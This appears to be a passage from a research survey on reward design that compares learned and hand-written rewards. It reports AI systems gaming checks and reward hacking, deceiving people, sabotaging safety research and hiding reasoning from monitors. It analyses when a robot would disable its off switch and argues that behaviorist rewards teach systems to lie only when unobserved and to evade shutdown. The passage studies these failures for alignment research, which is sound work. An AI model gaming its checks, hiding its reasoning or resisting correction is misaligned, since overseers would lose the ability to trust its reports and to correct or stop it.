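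A system that maximises this reward gives everyone short answers, including the 30 people who want long ones. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model can reduce this effect. If the starting model gave short and long answers equally often, the trained system would give short answers 70% of the time with a penalty weight β of 1, and 99.98% of the time with a β of 0.1. In both cases, the length of the answer doesn't depend on who is asking, so even with the larger penalty, many people get the answer they didn't want.

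Separate rewards can help when the groups are known and each supplies enough data. Google's algorithm fits different weights for different regions, and weights from one region predict routes less well in another. Palan and colleagues fit a reward to each person. But separate rewards don't resolve disagreements about one decision that applies to everyone, such as which requests a public chatbot should refuse.

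### What written rules offer

Written rules are useful for shared decisions because people can read them and argue about them. The designers of the CARLA simulator's reward published each term, so Knox and colleagues could calculate that the penalty for crashes was too small. If a rule says "prefer short answers", the 30 people who want long ones can see what they are objecting to. Whoever writes the rule can also deliberately side with them, for example by requiring full warnings in medical answers even if most users find them tedious.

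Written rules are also easier to change. In early training with the checklist method, the model sometimes produced an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, and gave it the maximum weight. To make the same change in a reward model, they would have had to collect or construct comparisons that penalised overviews, then check that retraining had not changed something else.

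A learned reward can be readable. Google's researchers found errors in the map by checking the links with the largest weights, which works because each weight belongs to a particular place. Other systems turn preferences into text. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a language model to write a rubric for each research question, and rewards it when the rubric ranks reports as people did. These rubrics predicted people's choices better than general rubrics written by hand, though they were right only about 65% of the time. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) also replaces a preference model, whose criteria are hidden in its weights, with an explicit rubric.

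Even when people can read the rules, they can disagree about what they mean. Spangher and colleagues cite a study of food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having the inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

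## Which kind of reward is easier to exploit?

A reward can rank ordinary examples well and still fail in training, as the score in CoastRunners did. Learned and hand-written rewards both have this weakness, but in different situations.

A learned reward is an estimate that is most accurate for behaviour like that in its data, but training for higher scores moves the policy away from that data. The policy also drops behaviour that the reward underrates and repeats behaviour that it overrates, so most of the errors that remain after training are overestimates.

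### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised too hard for a learned reward. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they fitted other, mostly much smaller, reward models to the labels. They then optimised a language model's answers for one of the fitted models and scored the results with the gold model.

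In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the fitted reward model selects the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher on the fitted reward model. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the fitted model's score kept rising.

To measure how far the answers had moved from the starting model's, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of the log-ratio that InstructGPT's training penalises. If d is its square root, the gold scores follow

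$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the fitted model's errors eat into the gain. The values differ between the two methods. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25:

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
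|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Picking from 60,000 answers looks best according to the fitted model's score. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n sampling after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they checked it on 60,000.

More comparisons and larger reward models both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than guessing. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the answers at any given distance from that model, though this result may depend on the settings used.

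Adding independent, normally distributed noise to the gold score can't explain why the gold score falls. If the fitted model's score differed from the gold score only by such noise, choosing answers by it would favor some that were overrated by chance, but the gold score would still rise. Either the noise isn't independent and normally distributed, or the model systematically overrates some kinds of answers.

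The problem also occurs in methods that use no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Length is easy to exploit because users tend to prefer long answers and reward models can pick up that preference, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes.

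A newer result ties the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simple model of the problem the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the KL divergence that the designer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling and may do harm. The logarithm grows slowly. If p is 0.01, the ceiling is about 3.3σ with 10,000 comparisons and 4.5σ with a million, so a hundred times the labels buys about 37% more.

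The proof assumes that true quality follows a normal distribution. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the teacher and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

### Small errors and large losses

A reward model can be accurate on held-out data and still be unsafe to train on. Suppose a robot can take route A, which is worth 1 point to its owner, or route B through a bog, which is worth 0. In the data, 999 out of 1,000 trips follow A. The learned reward correctly gives A 1 point but gives B 2. Its average error on the data is only 2 × 0.001 = 0.002, yet a robot trained on it always takes B because B earns the higher reward.

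Fluri and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that this is a general problem. For any average error above zero, there are data distributions for which a reward with that error can lead to a policy with high regret. They also prove that for a given distribution, a low enough error guarantees low regret. In the example, the robot prefers B only if the errors on the two routes add up to at least 1 point, which makes the average error at least 0.001, so any lower average is safe. But this threshold falls as the rarest behaviour's share of the data falls, and a language model can write countless bad answers that appear in no data set.

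Fluri and colleagues find that penalising movement away from the starting policy does not remove the problem either. If the starting policy takes B once in 1,000 trips, training on the faulty reward raises B's share of trips to 0.3% with a penalty weight β of 1, and to 96% with a β of 0.1.

Another option is to make the reward pessimistic, so that it gives lower scores to anything the data barely cover. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that training on the best-fitting reward can fail where training on a pessimistic one succeeds, provided the data cover enough of the right behaviour.

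In practice, too, a more accurate reward model can be less useful for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge short stories, using labels from a larger model that had learned from Reddit votes. Some judges reasoned in writing before choosing, and others answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but story-writing models trained on their choices did worse in seven of eight matched comparisons. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the writing model trained with the judge that answered at once reached a peak Elo rating of 961. The one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by the end of the main run.

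This may be because a judge's errors matter more on some pairs of stories than on others, which overall accuracy doesn't show. However, the larger model that supplied the labels also rated the final stories, and it was a quick judge too, so it may have favoured the same stories as similar judges. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

### A new learner on an old reward

Researchers can test whether a learned reward captures the task by freezing it and training a new policy on it from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues did this with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). Software with access to the true reward compared clips of the robot.

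The researchers varied how long the first policy trained while the reward was being learned, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the first policy ran better, but new policies trained on the finished reward ran worse. This is probably because a well-trained policy produces mostly clips of good running. The reward is then learned from little data on clumsy movement, which is where a new policy starts, or on how to get from clumsy to good. Christiano and colleagues' Pong program had the opposite problem, because its reward was learned only from early, clumsy play.

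A smaller experiment showed the errors directly. An agent had to stay in the inner of two rooms, so the data contained little about the outer one. A single neural network sometimes gave high rewards in the outer room by accident, and some new policies led the agent to them and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks, each fitted to a different sample of the comparisons, lowered these accidental rewards, and every new policy then did at least as well as the policy trained alongside the reward.

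McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward can't train a new policy has really learned a policy, with the reward as a helpful step. That policy may be enough for someone who needs only one robot, but the reward's failure to train a new one undermines the claim that a reward is more transferable than a copied policy. The tasks were simple, though, and in the grid worlds extra practice did not significantly worsen the failures.

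### Errors that come from the teacher

A learned reward can also be wrong even when it matches the teacher's judgements perfectly. In 2017, OpenAI's researchers asked people to compare clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists this case among the early examples of reward hacking.

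Adding thick white lines to the picture fixed the problem by changing what the teachers saw. More comparisons would not have helped, because people watching through the same camera would have made the same mistake. Averaging several reward models would not have helped either, because they would all have learned that mistake.

Flattery in language models is the same kind of failure. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user's mistaken view to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the updated model flattered users. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Someone who rates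 an answer shortly after reading it can tell whether it was pleasant but often can't tell whether it was correct.

Teachers can also lack knowledge that the task requires. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI asked people to rank answers to users who mentioned self-harm. Some favoured answers that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country.

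### Exploiting a written check

A hand-coded check does not become less accurate as the policy changes. If the correct answer to a sum is 42, a program that compares answers with 42 is as reliable after a million training steps as before the first. But the program doesn't evaluate anything else, such as how the policy arrived at 42.

With software tests this gap is wide. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes AI systems that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the set-up of the task. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked the models about such strategies, they disavowed them. Rogero's report reproduces METR's results for one task with different instructions added to the prompt:

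| Instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None added | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The evidence from 2026 is similar. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit an early version of one set of programming tasks about 80% of the time. The software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another set, and the reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having looked up a known solution. In those cases the tests correctly showed that the code worked, but working code didn't prove that Opus 4.8 had solved the problem itself.

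Exploit rates vary widely between models and tasks. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 leading models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and the lowest exploit rate was 0%. But Rogero reports that models that behave well on the standard tasks may start to exploit harder versions. Studies disagree on whether more capable models exploit checks more often. In early December 2026, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The report appears to be the tracker from the security start-up Gray Swan described in *Reward-Hacking* (2026), a German news item.

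These figures come from evaluations, where the score does not change the model. In training, a successful exploit earns reward, so the model becomes more likely to repeat it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures this effect. The researchers wrote an exact checking program, made seven flawed versions of it, and trained a model with 4 billion parameters on each, while the exact program scored every attempt in the background. Training on one over-generous check reduced the true reward in every repeat, and the reduction was usually significant. A second over-generous check, built differently, caused a larger reduction. So a flawed hand-written check can make the score and the true reward diverge, as Gao and colleagues found with learned rewards.

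Learning to exploit a task can also change how a model behaves outside it. In a 2025 study that Rogero summarises, Anthropic found that a model that learned to exploit its training tasks became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that exploits were allowed worked better, although nobody fully understands why, and later work found gaps in the method.

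### What developers use now

Checks that compare an answer with a known result are hard to exploit, and several developers rely on them where they can. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports using two equally weighted rules for mathematics, programming and logic, one rewarding a correct final answer and the other rewarding the right format for the reasoning and answer. It avoided neural reward models for these subjects because it had seen them exploited in long training runs, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. Trained with these rules alone, a first version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition for American school students.

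R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, which neither rule penalised. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added a third hand-written reward, equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance.

DeepSeek used learned rewards for general helpfulness and safety. It trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 comparisons made by one of its own language models, choosing pairs so that the better answers were not longer, on average, than the worse ones. It trained the safety reward model on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. The last stage of training had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400 because using them for more steps risked reward hacking.

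That stage raised R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, from 75.6 to 92.3, but barely changed its mathematics scores. Part of the ArenaHard gain may be an artefact, because the model that supplied the comparisons judged them using ArenaHard's prompt format.

Many tasks have no known answer to check the output against. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, rewards agree with the truth much less when a program cannot check them mechanically. Developers have tried to reduce this drop with rubrics and similar written criteria.

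*Rubrics as Rewards* gives each prompt its own list of 7 to 20 criteria. In one version, the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

$$r = \frac{w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \cdots + w_kc_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_k}$$

Each c is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets its criterion and 0 if not. Comparing an answer with a known result is the special case where there is only one criterion. The weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

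A weighted sum like this can be exploited. For example, a medical question might have two essential criteria, two important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that add up to 4.6. If the correct diagnosis is one of the essential criteria, an answer that gets it wrong but meets every other criterion still scores 3.6/4.6 = 0.78. In the paper's tests, showing the judge the criteria and letting it give one overall mark worked better, though that makes the reward harder to inspect.

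The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, the test with criteria written by physicians.

| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
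| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, so it probably favours models trained on rubrics. Even so, rubrics written without a reference answer barely beat simply comparing the model's answer with a reference answer, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the expertise in the references. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites work in which combining exact checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones did better than using either alone. It also cites work that uses rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

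Mu and colleagues used written rules for safety at OpenAI. They broke the company's policy into small yes-or-no statements, such as that an answer contains a short apology or that it judges the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer, and the total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + w_1\varphi_1 + w_2\varphi_2 + \cdots + w_N\varphi_N$$

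The first term is an ordinary reward model fitted to people's judgements of helpfulness. Each φ is one of these probabilities or a combination of several, and each type of request has about 20 φs. An algorithm fits the weights w to artificial examples that the written rules have already ranked. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

On a score that combines safety with usefulness, a model trained this way got 97.1. A model trained only to be helpful, with no safety training, got 95.8. A model trained on human safety judgements got only 91.7, because it learned to refuse too many harmless requests. The rules need a capable grader, however. The smallest grader tested judged 44% of the statements correctly, and the largest judged 94% correctly.

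A constitution is a more general set of written principles. In the method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model acts as the grader, comparing answers according to such principles, and a reward model learns from its choices. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as choosing the less harmful response leaves the grader to decide what counts as harm. They also add their rules directly to the reward in training, because a reward model fitted to the grader's choices may lose some of the detail. When a constitution is applied through a reward model, the grader can therefore misread a principle, and the reward model can wrongly extend the grader's choices to new answers.

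### Finding and repairing faults

A fault in a learned reward can be hard to trace even when its effects are obvious. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that took months to trace. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and later models used it even more. The first clue was that a "Nerdy" personality users could select produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

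OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs with these words in 76.2% of the data sets. The reward applied only to that personality, but the mentions spread to answers written without it, and some of those answers probably became training examples for later models. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company had to instruct the finished model to avoid mentioning goblins in its coding tool.

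If a written rule had awarded points for goblins, anyone reading it would have seen the problem. Mu and colleagues can also change their rules as easily as a checklist, for example by adding a statement about hotlines and refitting about 20 weights.

But reading a check can reveal only the faults in the check itself, and an agent can go around it. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands that its coding agents used to find solutions online, the agents tried other commands. Rogero also reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training, and the company noticed only when the system crashed in July 2026. OpenAI closed the gaps and carried on, but within days the models found another way to use the same system.

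Developers can look for such exploits in the reasoning that models write before they act. This works less well once a monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward, because a model can then learn to hide its reasoning and continue the exploit.

The main way to repair a learned reward is to keep asking people to compare examples of the policy's current behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues did. The new comparisons then include behaviour that the old reward overrated. A test suite has no equivalent, so someone has to notice the exploit and write another test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round brings a smaller gain. Fresh feedback also corrects only mistakes that the teachers can see, so more people watching the robot hand through the same camera would still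 have approved of the grasp.

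## Does learning the reward from people make an AI system safer?

Learned and written rewards can fail in the same way, because a system that treats its reward as final also maximises the mistakes in it. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose instead a system that would treat everything people supply, even a finished formula, as evidence about what they want, and would stay unsure where there is little evidence. Such a system would have a reason to be careful in unfamiliar situations and to let people correct it.

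The group studies this idea with assistance games, in which the robot's reward is whatever the person values, but the robot can't observe that directly and has to infer it from what the person does.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who writes a reward for a robot, tests it on grass and dirt paths, and never thinks about lava. Her reward therefore gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into lava when it later comes across some.

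Their method assumes that engineers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Let w be a guess at the true weights. Let φ be the average feature counts of a robot that follows the written reward in the training environment. Then

$$P(\text{written reward}\mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w\cdot\varphi}$$

The product w·φ is the return that this behaviour would earn if w were the true weights, and β measures how good the engineer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns the formula round:

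$$P(w\mid \text{written reward}) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\varphi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the written reward. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the engineer could have written, so a guess does not become more probable just because it gives every behaviour a high return.

Suppose the engineer in the field tested her robot on grass and bushes and left bog out of the formula, so a square of bog carries no penalty. The training field has no bog, so the feature count for bog is zero under any reward she might have written. Changing the penalty for bog therefore changes neither the exponential nor Z(w). Every possible penalty fits her formula equally well, and the robot's uncertainty about the bog penalty stays the same as it was at the start.

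Suppose the robot considers penalties of 0, 1 and 5 equally likely. In a new field, the straight route crosses six squares of grass and four of bog, and the detour crosses sixteen squares of grass.

| Cost of a bog square | Straight through | Way round | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as written | 6 | 16 | through |
| 2, the average guess | 14 | 16 | through |
| 5, the worst guess | 26 | 16 | round |

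A robot that is uncertain about the penalty for entering the bog may still enter it. If it maximises its average return, it behaves as if the average penalty were certain, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make their robot plan for the worst penalty among its guesses.

In a simulated grid world with dirt and grass in training and 5% lava in the test, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

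This caution has drawbacks. The researchers point out that the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava. The results also depend on what the planner treats as neutral. If one option counts as zero, a cautious planner picks it unless the other option is better under every guess. The method also needs a lot of information. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what the robot must know in advance, including the set of rewards the engineer chose from and the behaviour each would produce.

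No real engineers took part in the experiment, and the model of the engineer assumes random errors. Real designers can make the same systematic error, as many of the specialists in Booth and colleagues' study did. A robot designed to handle only random errors could then draw the wrong conclusion from their formulas.

Still, the method shows that a system can treat a reward as uncertain without learning it from demonstrations or comparisons. The safety benefit comes from keeping track of that uncertainty and acting on it. A reward model fitted to thousands of comparisons doesn't provide this benefit if the system is trained as though the model's scores were correct, which is the usual practice with language models.

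### The off-switch game

Uncertainty could also give a system a reason to accept correction. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would leave its off switch enabled.

In the game, the robot has a plan worth some amount U to a person. Only the person knows U. The robot can carry out the plan without asking the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by proposing the plan and waiting for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

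Suppose the plan is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. The average values are

$$\text{act: } 0.6\times 1 + 0.4\times(-2) = -0.2 \qquad \text{switch off: } 0 \qquad \text{defer: } 0.6\times 1 + 0.4\times 0 = 0.6$$

Deferring is best because the person stops the plan exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan might either help or do harm. This advantage requires the person's choice to depend on U. If lightning rather than a person sometimes hit the switch, the robot would learn nothing about the plan by waiting, and waiting would never be better than the best of the other two options.

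The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. The table shows the gain over whichever is better, acting or switching off. The last column is for a person who misjudges good and bad plans equally often.

| Probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Defer to a person who never errs | Gain from deferring | Error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 43% |
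| 90% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is 60% sure should defer even to someone who is wrong 40% of the time, but one that is 99% sure should bypass anyone who is wrong more than about 2% of the time.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which the person allows the plan with probability

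$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/k}}$$

where a larger k means a more error-prone person. If k is 1, the person allows the good plan 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. Deferring is then worth 0.34 to the robot that is 60% sure, which is still better than switching off. For the robot that is 90% sure, it is worth 0.63, less than the 0.7 from acting at once.

Sometimes a robot is right not to defer. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. When the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is

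$$\sigma^2 s - |\mu|\,c$$

Here s is how strongly, on average, the person's permission depends on the plan's value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the person is a toddler, s is close to zero.

In the paper's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. A designer therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible.

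*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the game more realistic by having the person send the robot a signal about their preferences. The robot uses a machine learning model to estimate what they want. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and it may disable the switch even then. The paper concludes that developers should avoid models that don't account for uncertainty.

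Both papers prove results about a single decision, and neither tests a trained system. They show what a robot would have reason to do if it maximised a person's reward while uncertain what that reward was, but they don't address whether training can produce such a robot.

### What happens when the robot has finished learning

A robot benefits from deferring to a person only while the person knows something that the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

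The Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed this point into an objection known as fully updated deference. The objection is that a robot unsure what people want does best by finding out, and once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that people have built to serve their preferences. The AI is unsure only about humanity's favourite colour, and it plans to fill the universe with paperclips of that colour.

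The robot in the field could have a smaller version of this problem. Suppose its designers let it consider many possible penalties for grass, bushes and bog, but didn't think of nests. After a year of watching its owner, it assigns a 99% probability to a certain route being good. The owner sees a nest on the route and reaches for the switch. The robot's model can explain this only as a mistake by the owner. If the robot expects its owner to make mistakes more than 2% of the time, disabling the switch is the better choice by its own estimate.

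One reply is that a robot that has learned people's aims correctly doesn't need correcting, and that no rational learner can stay unsure forever as evidence accumulates. Critics answer that people want an off switch for the case where the robot has learned the wrong thing. Much of the dispute depends on whether anyone can design a learning procedure that reaches the right answer given enough evidence. Fading deference does no harm if the robot has such a procedure, but otherwise uncertainty only postpones the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a reason to doubt that anyone can design one, because it means that the procedure must start from correct assumptions about how people choose. The delay still helps, though, because it gives the owner time to notice that the model leaves out nests.

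### Rewards from the world, adjusted by users

Another proposal, from Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), is to keep correcting the reward while the system works. (This is David Silver of DeepMind, not the Silver who worked on Crusher.) Silver and Sutton argue that an expert who approves a fitness plan after reading it is guessing at its effects, and that a system trained on such judgements can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates.

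They prefer what they call grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate, and a language tutor's on exam results. People's reports can be grounded too. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it tasted good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

Maximising any one of these measures would risk the kind of problem seen in CoastRunners, so the proposal has two levels. The user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network combines signals such as heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward that the system learns to maximise. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the combination in response. Human feedback is needed only to weight measurements taken from the world, so a little of it could guide a great deal of practice.

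Silver and Sutton argue that learning the reward from people could make systems safer. In their example, if a system began making far too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer chances to step in when systems act alone for long periods. They only sketch the design and report no experiments.

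Steven Byrnes (2025) replies in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a capable enough system would exploit any such reward. It could raise the step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise and preventing them from turning the system off. It could improve the Spanish results by bribing the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward would give the system a reason to pressure people into saying they were satisfied.

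Byrnes isn't sure how the two levels would work, because the description is short. On his reading, the upper level might choose weights for a hundred signals. He argues that if every combination of those signals leads a powerful system to behave dangerously, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help. He supports this with examples rather than a proof, and a defender could answer that some combinations would stay safe enough for people to have time to correct them.

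The GPT-4o update that flattered users gives each side some evidence. Users' ratings, which resemble the upper level of this proposal, helped cause the flattery, but OpenAI quickly withdrew the update, which is the sort of correction Silver and Sutton have in mind.

Byrnes agrees that developers can usually fix a system by watching what it does, switching it off and changing the reward. He expects this to work for a while, but thinks it would stop working once a system could foresee the correction and plan around it. The system might then behave well until its developers could no longer stop it.

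This argument is about systems that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning. Today's language models do not, but some people are trying to build systems that do. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by investors, Huang and Lin say that Silver's new London laboratory is working on a system that learns everything from its own experience, with no pre-training.

### Learning not to get caught

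Byrnes makes a broader argument in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an outside observer could see, meaning the system's actions and the state of the world. Game scores, software tests and reward models fitted to human judgements are all behaviorist, so his argument applies to both written and learned rewards.

He argues that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose a system has 100 chances to lie and a monitor is watching on 95 of them. Each lie earns 1 point if the monitor is off and loses 10 if it is watching. A system that always lies loses 945 points, and one that never lies gets 0. A system that can tell when the monitor is off, and lies only then, gets 5. Better monitoring makes that last strategy rarer and harder to learn, but as long as the monitor misses anything,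 a system can score higher by lying undetected than by always being honest.

One objection Byrnes considers is that developers could set traps, offering the system fake chances to misbehave and penalising it when it takes them. He thinks this would teach a capable system to recognise traps. Similarly, a prisoner punished for several failed escapes will still leave if a riot opens the gates. Another objection is that "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", so training should favour it. Byrnes answers that learning algorithms already handle such exceptions, for instance when they learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when the ghosts turn blue.

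A more promising idea is to make the monitor more capable as the system improves. Byrnes grants that AI assistants might keep a system from going far wrong, but says they would still miss some things and the system would learn to exploit those gaps.

The most obvious objection is that developers routinely train chatbots on human feedback, and the chatbots don't seem to be trying to escape human control. Byrnes agrees, but explains that these models get most of their ability from imitating human text, that reinforcement learning changes them relatively little, and that their training mostly rewards short tasks. He expects the danger to grow as reinforcement learning contributes more to models' abilities, and notes that models trained on verifiable rewards already lie and cheat more.

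METR and others have measured reward hacking, in which models learn to exploit gaps in a check. This fits the first step of this argument but doesn't show the rest. Byrnes says he doesn't mean obvious lies, which developers can see and train away. He also concedes that the argument isn't conclusive, because learning algorithms often miss the strategy with the highest reward. So far, his prediction of secret, long-term scheming rests on reasoning about future systems.

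He tentatively thinks that inverse methods don't solve the problem either. A powerful system would build its own model of the world, and someone would have to find the part of that model that represents a person or what that person wants. He also takes fully updated deference seriously, and doubts that a very powerful system would be safe if it wanted whatever a particular person wants at the moment.

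In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that such failures will return because reward functions are code, not natural language. Even when the reward is based on a rubric or constitution written in natural language, a trained model has to apply it, and he expects a strong learner to find the cases that model gets wrong.

Byrnes would prefer rewards that depend partly on what happens inside the system. People often feel bad about a theft that nobody saw, and he suspects that the brain's reward system responds to thoughts as well as actions. Nobody knows how to build this into an AI system. Trying could also backfire, because a system rewarded for having the right thoughts may learn only to appear to have them, just as models can learn to hide their reasoning from a monitor. Byrnes wants reward design to become a research field of its own. He complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement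 learning will probably have a few paragraphs on choosing the reward, with the rest on maximising it.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Even a perfect reward may not produce a system that pursues what the reward measures. The system's goal is whatever its behaviour aims at after training, and several goals can earn the same reward.

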